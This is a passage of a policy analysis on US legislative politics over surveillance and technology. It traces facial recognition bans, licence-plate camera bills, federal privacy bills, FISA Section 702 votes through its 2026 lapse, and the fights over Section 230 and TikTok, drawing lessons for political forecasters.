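| July 2019 | FACE Protection Act | Federal agencies need a court order to use facial recognition | 8 Democrats |
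| November 2019 | Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act | Federal agents need a warrant to track someone for more than three days | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican |
| June 2020 | Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | Federal use stops until Congress allows it | 4 Democrats |
| June 2021 | The same moratorium | As above | 7 Democrats, 1 independent |
| March 2023 | The same moratorium | As above | 7 Democrats, 1 independent |
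| September 2026 | The same moratorium | As above | 13 Democrats |

None of them became law. Part of the reason was turnover among the people who had announced the agreement. Cummings died in October 2019. At a third hearing in January 2020, his successor, Carolyn Maloney, promised a comprehensive bill in the "near future," and Defense Daily reported that Republican leaders on the committee also planned legislation. Two months later Meadows left Congress to become Trump's chief of staff, and Jordan took the top Republican post on a different committee. The pandemic had also begun to crowd out other business. Maloney's committee never sent a comprehensive bill to the floor.

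However, the agreement was already weak while all three men were in place. LegiScan's *FACE Protection Act of 2019* (2019) lists no Republican sponsor for the July bill, which died in Cummings's committee. The bill would have required a court order, and Jordan had complained in May that the FBI did not need a warrant. Some Republicans may have held back because they were waiting for the committee's own bill.

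The members also disagreed about limits on companies. At a January 2020 hearing, Jordan said he did not want to impede private-sector innovation, according to Patterson's *House Oversight Exploring Facial Recognition Legislation*. He said at the same hearing that his "real concern" was government. Ocasio-Cortez and several witnesses had wanted limits on both government and companies, so a bill broad enough for them risked losing his support.

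The June 2020 moratorium bill went further than anything Jordan had endorsed. It had no end date, and it would have denied certain federal grants to state and local police unless they adopted a similar ban (Common Dreams, *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition*, 2020). A Republican who voted for it out of distrust of the FBI would also have risked the local sheriff's funding.

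### Bans in cities and states

Local governments acted much faster. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first major American city to do so, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that summer.

Support grew after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread nationwide. Within three weeks, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a federal law. Amazon's shareholders had rejected a proposal to stop sales to governments on the day of Cummings's first hearing, VentureBeat reported. A forecaster who took that vote as the company's settled position would have been proved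 wrong within about a year. The companies' decisions had a limited effect on policing, though, because specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling.

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. Virginia's legislature passed a restriction in early 2021 with support from both parties. From 1 July that year, local police could not buy or use the software unless a later state law expressly allowed it, though the state police were exempt.

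Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their rules in 2022. Virginia replaced its restriction with a law that took effect on 1 July, exactly a year after the original. Police could again use facial recognition for listed purposes, provided the software had scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in federal tests. They could not use it to track people in public in real time, or use a match as grounds for a warrant. On 21 July the New Orleans council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the technology in investigating violent crime, 19 months after banning it.

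Rising homicide is the most common explanation for the reversals. Reuters reported in May 2022 that homicides in New Orleans had risen 67 per cent over two years compared with the previous two, and the city's police superintendent was asking the council to repeal its ban. The timing fits, but crime alone cannot explain which bans survived, because Portland, Oregon, kept the ban it had passed in September 2020 even though homicides there more than doubled between 2019 and 2021.

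The effect of lobbying is harder to assess, and no one has measured it. Police leaders and the Security Industry Association, which represents suppliers, pressed for rules instead of bans, and Reuters gave increased lobbying as one cause of the technology's comeback. But they had also opposed many of the original bans, so their opposition alone does not explain why they won in 2022 after losing in 2020. They also lost in 2022 in Colorado, which restricted police use and temporarily barred public schools from signing new contracts for the software, despite the industry's testimony. Rising crime probably made legislators more willing to listen to police and the industry.

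Virginia's 2021 restriction anticipated a later law allowing police use and set conditions that law would have to meet, so some legislators could have voted for both without changing their minds. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was also temporary. It began in January 2020 with a three-year limit, and legislators let it lapse. New Orleans had set no such limit, so its vote was more clearly a reversal.

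Even there, the change came largely from new council members, who held five of the seven seats by January 2022. Every member was a Democrat at both votes, so a forecast based on party would have missed the reversal. In Virginia, Republicans won the governorship and the lower house in November 2021, which may have helped the new law, but its sponsor, Scott Surovell, was a Democratic senator.

### Face scanning and licence-plate cameras in 2026

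By 2026 the argument in Congress had moved from local police towards immigration enforcement. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) were using facial recognition to identify people and check their citizenship. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that campaigns against the practice, ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. In February, four Democrats introduced a bill to ban both agencies from using the technology (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, press release, 2026).

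The wider moratorium returned in September. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes a ban on federal systems that identify people by face, voice or gait, which only a new act of Congress could lift. People could sue over unlawful use of these systems, and courts could not admit evidence gathered in violation of the ban. All 13 sponsors it names are Democrats. Three of them, Ayanna Pressley, Rashida Tlaib and Eleanor Holmes Norton, had questioned witnesses at the May 2019 hearing, but the list includes none of the Republicans who spoke there.

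No Republican was among the bill's named sponsors in 2021 or 2023 either, when Biden was president. Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* and a press release from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), list the same eight people. Reluctance to take a tool away from Trump's immigration agents therefore can't fully explain the party's absence, and Republican objections to the remedy must account for much of it.

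Some of those Republicans still want limits on surveillance and now focus on automatic licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing cars. Police can search the records to reconstruct where someone has driven. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, links its cameras into a national network. Reports of officers using the network to stalk former partners helped turn opinion against it. Four of the bills introduced in the autumn of 2026 propose widely different remedies.

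| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flock-Off Act | Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, Republicans | No federal money for the cameras, except at the border or for tolls |
| FLAFO Act | Greg Steube, Republican | Federal agencies need a warrant, and police must adopt similar rules to receive Justice Department grants |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Josh Hawley, Republican | Officers need written approval to search, data lasts ten days, and the cameras cannot use facial recognition |
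| Ban Flock Act | Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez, progressives | No federal use, and state and local governments lose federal funds unless they ban police use |

Massie is the clearest link to 2019. At the May hearing he asked whether defendants could challenge a match, then said he was also worried about a system that never made mistakes. Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) lists his cosponsors as four Republicans and one Democrat, Ro Khanna. Khanna and two of the Republicans, Paul Gosar and Chip Roy, sat on the Oversight Committee in 2019, as did Steube, who attended the May hearing. These members have stayed wary of surveillance for seven years, but the Republicans among them have not joined the Democrats' moratorium.

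Massie's exception for the border suggests that some Republicans will restrain police cameras more readily than immigration enforcement. Rep. Greg Steube's bill fits that pattern less well. His office's *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless ‘Flock Safety’ Surveillance* mentions exceptions only for immediate threats to life and safety and for national security.

In YouGov surveys cited by Reason, public opposition to police use of the cameras rose from 33 to 46 per cent in the year to August 2026. Among Republicans it rose only from 29 to 33 per cent, so most of the increase came from Democrats and independents.

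The camera bills have an advantage over the promises of 2019 because Republicans have put their names to specific texts. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that observers think legislation has a real chance. But the sponsors have not agreed on a remedy. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Smalley that Congress must unite around a single bill and that only a ban would fully protect people. Hawley's bill would leave the cameras in place. The progressives' bill is not an absolute ban either, since Congress could later permit specific police uses if data were deleted after 48 hours, according to *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026). That exception might be a starting point for a compromise.

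### What a forecaster could have known in June 2019

A careful forecaster in June 2019 would have split Cummings's prediction into separate questions. Some bill was nearly certain to be introduced, and one was within two months. The committee was much less likely to approve a moratorium with Republican votes, because Jordan had asked for a "time out" without endorsing any text, and the members disagreed about whether to restrain companies as well. To become law, a bill also needed support from the Republican Senate and Trump, whose technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned on the day of the first hearing against stifling innovation.

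The transcript also showed whom each member feared. Cummings talked about the Baltimore police, Jordan about the FBI and the IRS, and Ocasio-Cortez about companies and ICE. Jordan feared the FBI even though Trump was already president, because he thought some of its staff were hostile to Trump. But a forecaster could still have expected such fears to shift with control of the agencies, and a presidential election was only 17 months away. By 2026 Trump's appointees ran both the FBI and ICE, and Democrats had made immigration agents central to their case for a ban.

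No one could have predicted Cummings's death, the pandemic or George Floyd's murder from the hearings. A forecaster could still have allowed for surprises by making less confident forecasts for later years, especially about local bans that a newly elected council could repeal by a simple majority.

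## Privacy and surveillance: near-unanimous votes that produced no law

The members of Congress who agreed about facial recognition in 2019 never had to vote on a comprehensive bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee did vote on one for consumer privacy, approving the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. The ADPPA would have been the first federal law to set general rules for what companies may do with personal data, but the full House never voted on it.

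Votes on government surveillance have been much closer. Since 2013 the House has voted repeatedly on what intelligence agencies may do with Americans' communications, and most of those votes have split both parties.

### What the 53 votes agreed on

The ADPPA would have let companies collect, use and share only the data they needed to provide a product or service, or for listed purposes such as security. Most American privacy rules rely instead on "notice and choice", under which a company discloses its practices in a privacy policy and customers who object have to opt out.

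The bill came out of talks among the senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of the House and Senate commerce committees. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, recounts that Democrat Frank Pallone and Republicans Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker reached a deal without the fourth negotiator, Maria Cantwell. She was the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, where the deal would go next.

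Three disputes have run through every attempt at a federal privacy law. One is over preemption. Companies want a federal law to override stricter state laws, while states with strict laws want it to set a minimum they can exceed. The ADPPA came closer to the companies' position. It would have overridden state rules on the subjects it covered, but not state civil rights laws or general consumer protection laws.

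Another dispute is whether individuals should be able to sue a company that breaks the law. Supporters of private lawsuits doubt that regulators have the staff to catch most violations, and businesses fear expensive class actions over technical faults. The ADPPA would have let people seek compensation for a range of violations, within limits on scope and procedure. California's law allows private suits only over data breaches.

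The last dispute is about civil rights. The ADPPA would have prohibited discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. This brought civil rights groups into what had been a debate between privacy advocates and business, and 48 organisations urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a vote. Some Republicans disliked the provision, although a House Republican staff draft from earlier in 2022 had included a similar one.

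Kerry, who has long argued for a federal law, calls the result a grand bargain in which Democrats accepted preemption in return for strong protections and some right to sue. In 2019 he had classed preemption and private lawsuits as "endgame" issues. Drafters already had plenty of model text for both, so the remaining choice was political, and negotiators would leave it until last. Early agreement on a privacy bill is therefore weak evidence that it will become law, because the hardest choices are still to come.

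### California and the Speaker

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed amending the bill's preemption clause to preserve any state law that gave consumers greater protection than the ADPPA. The amendment lost 8–48, and nearly all its support came from California. Only Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, then voted against the bill, so at least six of the amendment's eight supporters did not oppose it.

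Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* describes the campaign that followed. California's privacy agency voted to oppose the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom and other state leaders contacted Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. She said that the bill "must continue to protect Californians" and never scheduled a vote.

The Californians argued that their law was stronger. Three advocacy groups compared the two on 25 points and judged the ADPPA stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the rest about equal. One of the three, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, worked closely on the federal bill, so its scoring is not neutral. But few privacy experts outside California disagreed with the overall verdict. California's agency had another reason to object, since the bill would have ended much of its power to write its own rules.

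Pelosi could have asked for the bill to set a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling, but that would probably have cost it its Republican votes. Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat who helped to write the bill, called Eshoo's amendment "a poison pill". The bill probably had a majority in the House, since Brookings expected it to pass if Pelosi allowed a vote, and Kerry later wrote that some influential Californians had been willing to defy her. The 53–2 vote measured support among committee members, and Pelosi and Cantwell, who could each stop the bill, were not on the committee.

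Warning signs were visible on the day of the vote, when almost all the opposition came from the Speaker's home state. A forecaster would have caught this by looking beyond the vote count and asking what each gatekeeper's home state stood to lose.

### The bill that lost its supporters in 2024

After Republicans won the House in 2022, McMorris Rodgers became chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. In 2024 she and Cantwell proposed the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which was similar to the ADPPA. A subcommittee approved it on 23 May.

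McMorris Rodgers then cut the civil rights section from the version for the full committee's markup on 27 June because some Republicans objected to it. The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reports that the deleted section ran to 13 pages. It would have prohibited discrimination, required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems, and let people opt out of AI decisions about things like housing and credit.

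The coalition broke up within days. The Lawyers' Committee, which in 2022 had rated the ADPPA above California's law, urged legislators to vote against APRA. Fifty-five civil rights and privacy organisations asked the House committee to postpone the markup and promised to oppose the bill unless the section was restored. The bill also lost Democratic support. The markup was cancelled, and McMorris Rodgers issued a statement about it four minutes before the scheduled start.

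Her concession did not win over key Republicans. Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, had reportedly warned her against holding the markup. In the Senate, Ted Cruz objected to private lawsuits, which the deletion did not address. Fifteen state attorneys general had also asked Congress to drop preemption.

The departing groups had accepted preemption in exchange for civil rights protections, and the new draft kept preemption but removed the protections. Their views on privacy had not changed, so a forecaster who had recorded them simply as supporters of a federal privacy law would have expected them to stay. It would be more useful for a forecaster to record the provision that each group joined for, and to treat the group's support as lost if that provision is removed.

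### Federal privacy legislation in 2026

In 2025 the new committee chair, Brett Guthrie, gave up on a joint bill and had a group of Republicans write one. They released a draft of the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It borrows most of its text from existing state laws and would broadly displace them. It gives individuals no right to sue and bars the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy regulator, from enforcing the bill's only clause on civil rights violations. It also returns to notice and choice, letting companies collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclose but requiring consent to process sensitive data.

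On all three disputes, the draft is further from the Democrats' position than either earlier bill. In 2022, Brookings called it "a fair bet" that a Republican House would do less to protect privacy and more to preempt the states. That prediction looked wrong in 2024, when a Republican chair proposed a bill similar to the ADPPA, but it came true two years later under a different chair.

At a hearing in June 2026, Guthrie defended the draft by saying "We're competing with China to innovate," according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Business groups supported it. Opponents called it weak and said it favoured companies over consumers, as Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports. A companion bill on financial data was still under consideration in August, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial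 Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). In June, House negotiators put some provisions on privacy and data brokers into a separate bipartisan deal on children's online safety, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and delay has made one harder to pass. Five states had such laws in late 2022, 20 had them by June 2024, and 22 by June 2026. As with car emissions in the 1960s, the spread of state laws has made companies want a federal one more. But it also means that more state officials have a law of their own to defend. Most of the state laws follow the same template, so companies may find the differences tolerable. A federal law preempting state AI laws could become harder to pass for the same reasons if more states pass AI laws that resemble one another.

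Democrats will control the committee from January 2027, and they are unlikely to start from the SECURE Data Act. Kerry thought a change of party control might push both sides towards a deal during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, but he added that similar incentives had failed before.

### Phone surveillance under Bush and Obama

In December 2005, when George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been listening to some Americans' international calls without court approval. In June 2013, when Barack Obama was president, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The Pew Research Center compared public reactions to the two programmes.

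| Found the NSA's surveillance acceptable | January 2006 (Bush) | June 2013 (Obama) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% |
| All adults | 51% | 56% |

Republicans went from 38 points more accepting than Democrats to 12 points less, a swing of 50 points. The total rose only 5 points and did not show this change between the parties, which was also true of the total in Pew's later figures on confidence in AI regulation.

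The 2006 question was about secret listening without a court's approval, while the 2013 question was about tracking call records under secret court orders. The second practice sounds milder, which may explain some of the rise in acceptance among Democrats, but it cannot explain why Republicans became less accepting. Most likely, many people were judging the president who ran the programme, though some Republicans may also have objected to surveillance that covered nearly everyone.

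### House votes that split both parties

Six weeks after the first Snowden stories, Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence spending bill to end the bulk collection of phone records. Obama and the House leaders of both parties opposed it. It failed by 205 votes to 217 on 24 July 2013, as ProPublica's *Who Missed House Vote 412 (July 24, 2013)?* (2015) records.

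The House had voted 409–12 the same day for an amendment by Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, that barred the NSA from using the bill's funds to target Americans or store the content of their communications. It largely restated existing law and left the phone records programme alone, so members could vote for privacy without giving anything up. Anyone who took the 409 votes as support for restraining the NSA would have overestimated that support by about 200 votes.

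Later votes mostly concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their calls and messages with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected data for an American's messages without a warrant. Critics want to require a warrant for those searches.

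In 2014 the House voted 293–123 for an amendment from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that would have cut off funds for such searches. The House passed it again in 2015, 255–174, but neither version survived negotiations with the Senate. In June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, the House rejected it 198–222.

The warrant requirement came closest to passing as a direct change to Section 702 on 12 April 2024, when an amendment from Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, failed on a 212–212 tie. Speaker Johnson voted against it. He had criticised the FBI's misuse of the database as an ordinary member, but said classified briefings had given him a different perspective.

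The table shows three attempts to restrict surveillance. The 2018 attempt, also from Amash, was a broad rewrite of Section 702 that included a warrant requirement.

| Vote to restrict surveillance | President | Republicans for–against | Democrats for–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records, July 2013 | Obama (D) | 94–134 | 111–83 |
| Section 702 rewrite, January 2018 | Trump (R) | 58–178 | 125–55 |
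| Section 702 warrant, April 2024 | Biden (D) | 128–86 | 84–126 |

Between 2018 and 2024, support rose from 25 to 60 per cent among Republicans who voted and fell from 69 to 40 per cent among Democrats. Legislators, like voters, were apparently more willing to restrict surveillance when the other party ran it. However, the 2024 amendment was narrower, which could have attracted some Republicans.

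Democrats held the White House in both 2013 and 2024, but control of the presidency does not explain the first vote, in which most House Democrats voted to restrain their own president and most House Republicans voted to support him. Between the two votes, the FBI investigated Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and obtained surveillance orders against a former adviser with applications that contained serious errors. The FBI obtained those orders under a different part of FISA, but the episode gave Republicans a lasting grievance against the bureau.

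### Legislators who kept their positions

Massie and Lofgren voted for all three restrictions, under presidents of both parties, and Pelosi voted against all three. In the Senate, the Democrat Ron Wyden and the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against renewing Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and opposed renewal again in 2026. A forecaster would have done far better using these legislators' records than their party labels.

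We can estimate how many others behave this way from votes on renewing Section 702 without a warrant requirement. A Republican who opposes renewal under Trump, or a Democrat who opposed it under Biden, is defying a president of their own party. The 2026 figures come from the Washington Examiner's *42 House Democrats bail Johnson out on three-year extension* (2026) and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

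| House vote on renewal | President | Result | Republicans against | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Trump | 256–164 | 45 | 65 |
| April 2024 | Biden | 273–147 | 88 | 147 |
| April 2026, three years | Trump | 235–191 | 22 | 42 |
| June 2026, short extension | Trump | 198–218 | 19 | 7 |

In 2024, under Biden, 88 House Republicans voted against renewal, but only 22 did so in 2026 under Trump. The 2024 law had tightened some rules on FBI searches, and the April 2026 bill added more oversight, so a few of the others may have been satisfied. Even so, only about 20 House Republicans seem willing to resist their own president over surveillance. The Democratic group is larger, as 59 Democrats voted against the renewal that Biden wanted in 2024.

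A minority in each party held its position for a decade, but most legislators changed theirs depending on which party held the presidency, much as voters had. Support for the warrant requirement overstated the size of that minority, because the 128 Republicans who backed the Biggs amendment did so while a Democratic president oversaw the FBI.

Trump also changed his position. He signed the 2018 renewal, then wrote "KILL FISA" on social media in April 2024, while out of office. In April 2026 he called for another renewal (Silverio 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*).

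Some of the reformers are also hard to classify. Biggs defended privacy during the 2026 debate but missed the June vote. Chip Roy of Texas, who had backed the warrant in 2024, voted in April 2026 for a rule that would have let a renewal reach the floor, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*. Voting for a rule does not commit a member to the bill, but other Republican privacy advocates used the rule vote to block the renewal.

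### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Republican defections defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, so Congress extended it to the end of the month. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal with Democratic help. The bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) identified as an obstacle in the Senate. A day later Congress passed a 45-day extension instead, which the House approved 261–111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

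Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, based much of his case against the three-year bill on who would enforce it. NOTUS quotes his complaint that the system relied on Kash Patel, Trump's FBI director, "to be the check and balance against Kash Patel."

Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a Senate vote to advance an extension failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. Six days later, only seven House Democrats voted for a short extension, down from 42 for the three-year bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a firm supporter of the programme, compared giving Pulte these powers to putting a machine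 gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old". The law lapsed on 12 June.

One appointment had moved about 35 Democratic votes in six weeks under the same president. An AI measure that gives a federal agency power to block models could similarly lose supporters if they distrust the official who would use that power.

The lapse also shows how an expiry date helps legislators who want change. If Congress fails to renew a surveillance law, the government loses its authority under that law, whereas companies carry on as before when privacy negotiations fail. A similar deadline in 2015 helped reformers end the bulk collection of phone records, two years after Amash's amendment failed. An appeals court had just ruled the programme unlawful, which also put pressure on Congress.

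Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the deadline's effect has been delayed because existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, want to renew the law before their party takes control of Congress. One Republican senator has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill.

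In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that Himes expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until the new year. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The two men have opposed each other on a warrant requirement for years, and both expect the new Congress to be more favourable to it. Their agreement is better evidence than either forecast alone, although each man also has a reason to make his forecast, since Himes wants Republicans to act quickly and Wyden wants his allies to wait.

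## Social media: shared hostility, opposite aims

In 2020 the leaders of both parties called for the repeal of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Joe Biden demanded its immediate revocation in January, and Donald Trump tweeted "REVOKE 230!" in May. They wanted repeal for opposite reasons, and the law is still in force.

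### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability, so companies had a reason to leave everything up. Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove that reason, and Congress passed it in 1996.

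Under Section 230, courts may not treat a site as the publisher of its users' posts. If someone posts something libelous on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but usually not Facebook. The section also protects a site from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Neither protection applies to federal crimes or copyright infringement.

Many Democrats objected to the legal protection for hosting posts. They wanted the companies to remove more, after Russian operatives used Facebook and Twitter to influence the 2016 election and false claims about vaccines later spread on both. Many Republicans objected to the protection for removing posts, because they thought the companies already removed too much, especially from conservatives.

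The two parties' bills differed in the same way. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed removing large platforms' immunity unless the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) certified that they moderated without political bias. This would have discouraged companies from removing posts. Two years later Mark Warner and two other Democratic senators proposed a bill that would have encouraged removal by letting people sue platforms over harassment, civil rights violations and wrongful death.

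Outright repeal would probably have disappointed Republicans. Companies that could be sued over users' posts would have deleted more of them, and the First Amendment would still have protected a private company's choice of what to carry. Some politicians may have wanted the threat of repeal, to pressure the companies, more than repeal itself.

Trump tested his party's commitment in December 2020, when he vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left Section 230 unchanged. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, with 109 Republicans voting to override, and the Senate followed. Many of those Republicans were hostile to the platforms, but few considered that issue more important than military pay.

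### Republican opinion of the platforms, 2016 to 2026

Republican complaints became prominent in May 2016, when former Facebook contractors told the website Gizmodo that colleagues had kept conservative stories out of Facebook's trending news list. John Thune, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and now leads the Senate's Republicans, demanded an explanation from the company. In August 2018 Trump tweeted that social media was "totally discriminating" against conservatives. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son Hunter. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, Twitter banned Trump and Facebook suspended him.

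Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether social media sites intentionally censor political views they find objectionable.

| Say censorship is likely | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| Democrats | 62% | 59% | 74% |

Republican suspicion of social media companies was already so high in 2018 that it had little room to grow. Most of the later change came from Democrats, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X and restored Trump's account. The parties agree less than they appear to, since a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2020 could give the same answer while thinking of different owners and victims.

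Pew's surveys of the platform's users show the effect of the new owner more directly. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Republican users who called it mostly good for American democracy rose from 17 to 53 per cent, while the share of Democratic users who did fell from 47 to 26 per cent. The two surveys did not cover the same people, since some Democrats left and some Republicans joined in those years.

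Other owners moved towards Trump after his second victory. Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025 and attended the inauguration two weeks later with Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google. Meta also paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension.

The reconciliation was incomplete. Trump's FTC still took Meta to trial in April 2025, in an antitrust case that the company later won, and asked the public for examples of censorship by platforms. Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, kept attacking Meta over its treatment of children. A platform's owner could address the complaint about censorship by changing the moderation rules, but that didn't resolve the complaint about children and may have made it worse.

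### Trump's reversal on TikTok

TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, gave Republicans another reason to distrust a platform. In July 2020 Trump said "we're banning them from the United States", according to PolitiFact. He issued an order against the app in August and told ByteDance to sell its American business in a second order about a week later. Courts blocked the ban, the sale never happened, and Biden revoked the ban in 2021.

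Congress returned to the idea in March 2024 with a bill requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, and the House voted on it only a week after its introduction, News From The States reported. By then Trump had changed sides. On 7 March, six days before the vote, he wrote that a ban would help Facebook, which he blamed for his defeat in 2020. He had also recently met Jeff Yass, a Republican donor with a large stake in ByteDance, though he said they had not discussed TikTok.

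His objection had little effect on the vote, and the bill passed 352–65. ProPublica's *House Vote 86* lists 197 Republicans for it and 15 against, and 155 Democrats for it and 50 against. The Senate did not take up the bill by itself, so House leaders put a revised version into a foreign aid package. That version passed the House with 58 votes against, and the Senate approved the whole package 79–18 on 23 April. The Senate tally is a poor measure of opinion on TikTok because Hawley and Marco Rubio, two of the app's fiercest critics, voted against the package.

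Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, later told Medill on the Hill (2025) that House Republicans would probably not have voted for the ban if Trump had opposed it as he did by January 2025. The March vote is evidence against Booker's claim, because Trump had already publicly opposed the ban. But Trump was then a candidate and still called the app a security risk, so Booker may be right that Republicans would have voted differently if Trump had opposed the ban as president.

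Trump's opposition hardened during the campaign. In September he told people to vote for him if they wanted to save TikTok, and in December he asked the Supreme Court to delay the law. The court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and the app went offline for about half a day around the 19 January deadline. The next day Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Brookings notes that Trump did not certify this.

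Few Republicans had to choose publicly between Trump and the law. Press reports between November 2024 and June 2025 record at least 13 who took a fairly clear position, not counting Rand Paul and Thomas Massie, who had opposed the law from the start.

| Reaction to Trump's change of position | Republicans |
|---|---|
| Accepted a reversal or delay | Jim Jordan, Marco Rubio, Mike Waltz, Ashley Hinson, John Kennedy |
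| Objected, or still wanted a sale or a ban | Young Kim, Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Roger Wicker, Josh Hawley, Darin LaHood, Thom Tillis, Mike Rounds |

Jordan, who had voted for the TikTok divestment bill, said he had "no problem" with Trump changing it, according to Communications Daily's *Republicans Soften on TikTok Divestment After Trump Comments* (2024). Rubio still had concerns but added that he was not the president. Rubio and Waltz were joining Trump's administration, which gave them more reason than most to follow him. Kim, by contrast, told Semafor that there was "no gray area" (*Trump's TikTok order tests Republicans*, 2025). Tillis was ready to see the app go offline.

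The count of eight objectors to five followers overstates the resistance, because reporters look for dissent and most of the 197 House Republicans who had voted for the bill said nothing. The objections were also mild. In the Washington Examiner's *Republicans frustrated as Trump ignores TikTok law again*, Rounds complained that Trump was "pushing it" legally, then said TikTok was not a top priority. Congress neither repealed the law nor tried to make Trump enforce it, so legislators could formally keep their 2024 position while the president did the opposite, and no roll call shows how many of them changed their minds.

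Democrats were not eager for a ban either. Biden had left enforcement to Trump, and some Democrats feared that a shutdown would anger young voters. Senator Mark Kelly did not oppose the June extension, although Warner and Chuck Schumer accused Trump of breaking the law.

Republican voters moved further than their legislators, but Trump does not explain all of the change. Pew found that Republican support for a ban fell from 60 per cent in March 2023 to 39 per cent in early 2025. It had already fallen to 50 per cent in autumn 2023, months before he changed sides. Democratic support also fell, from 43 to 30 per cent.

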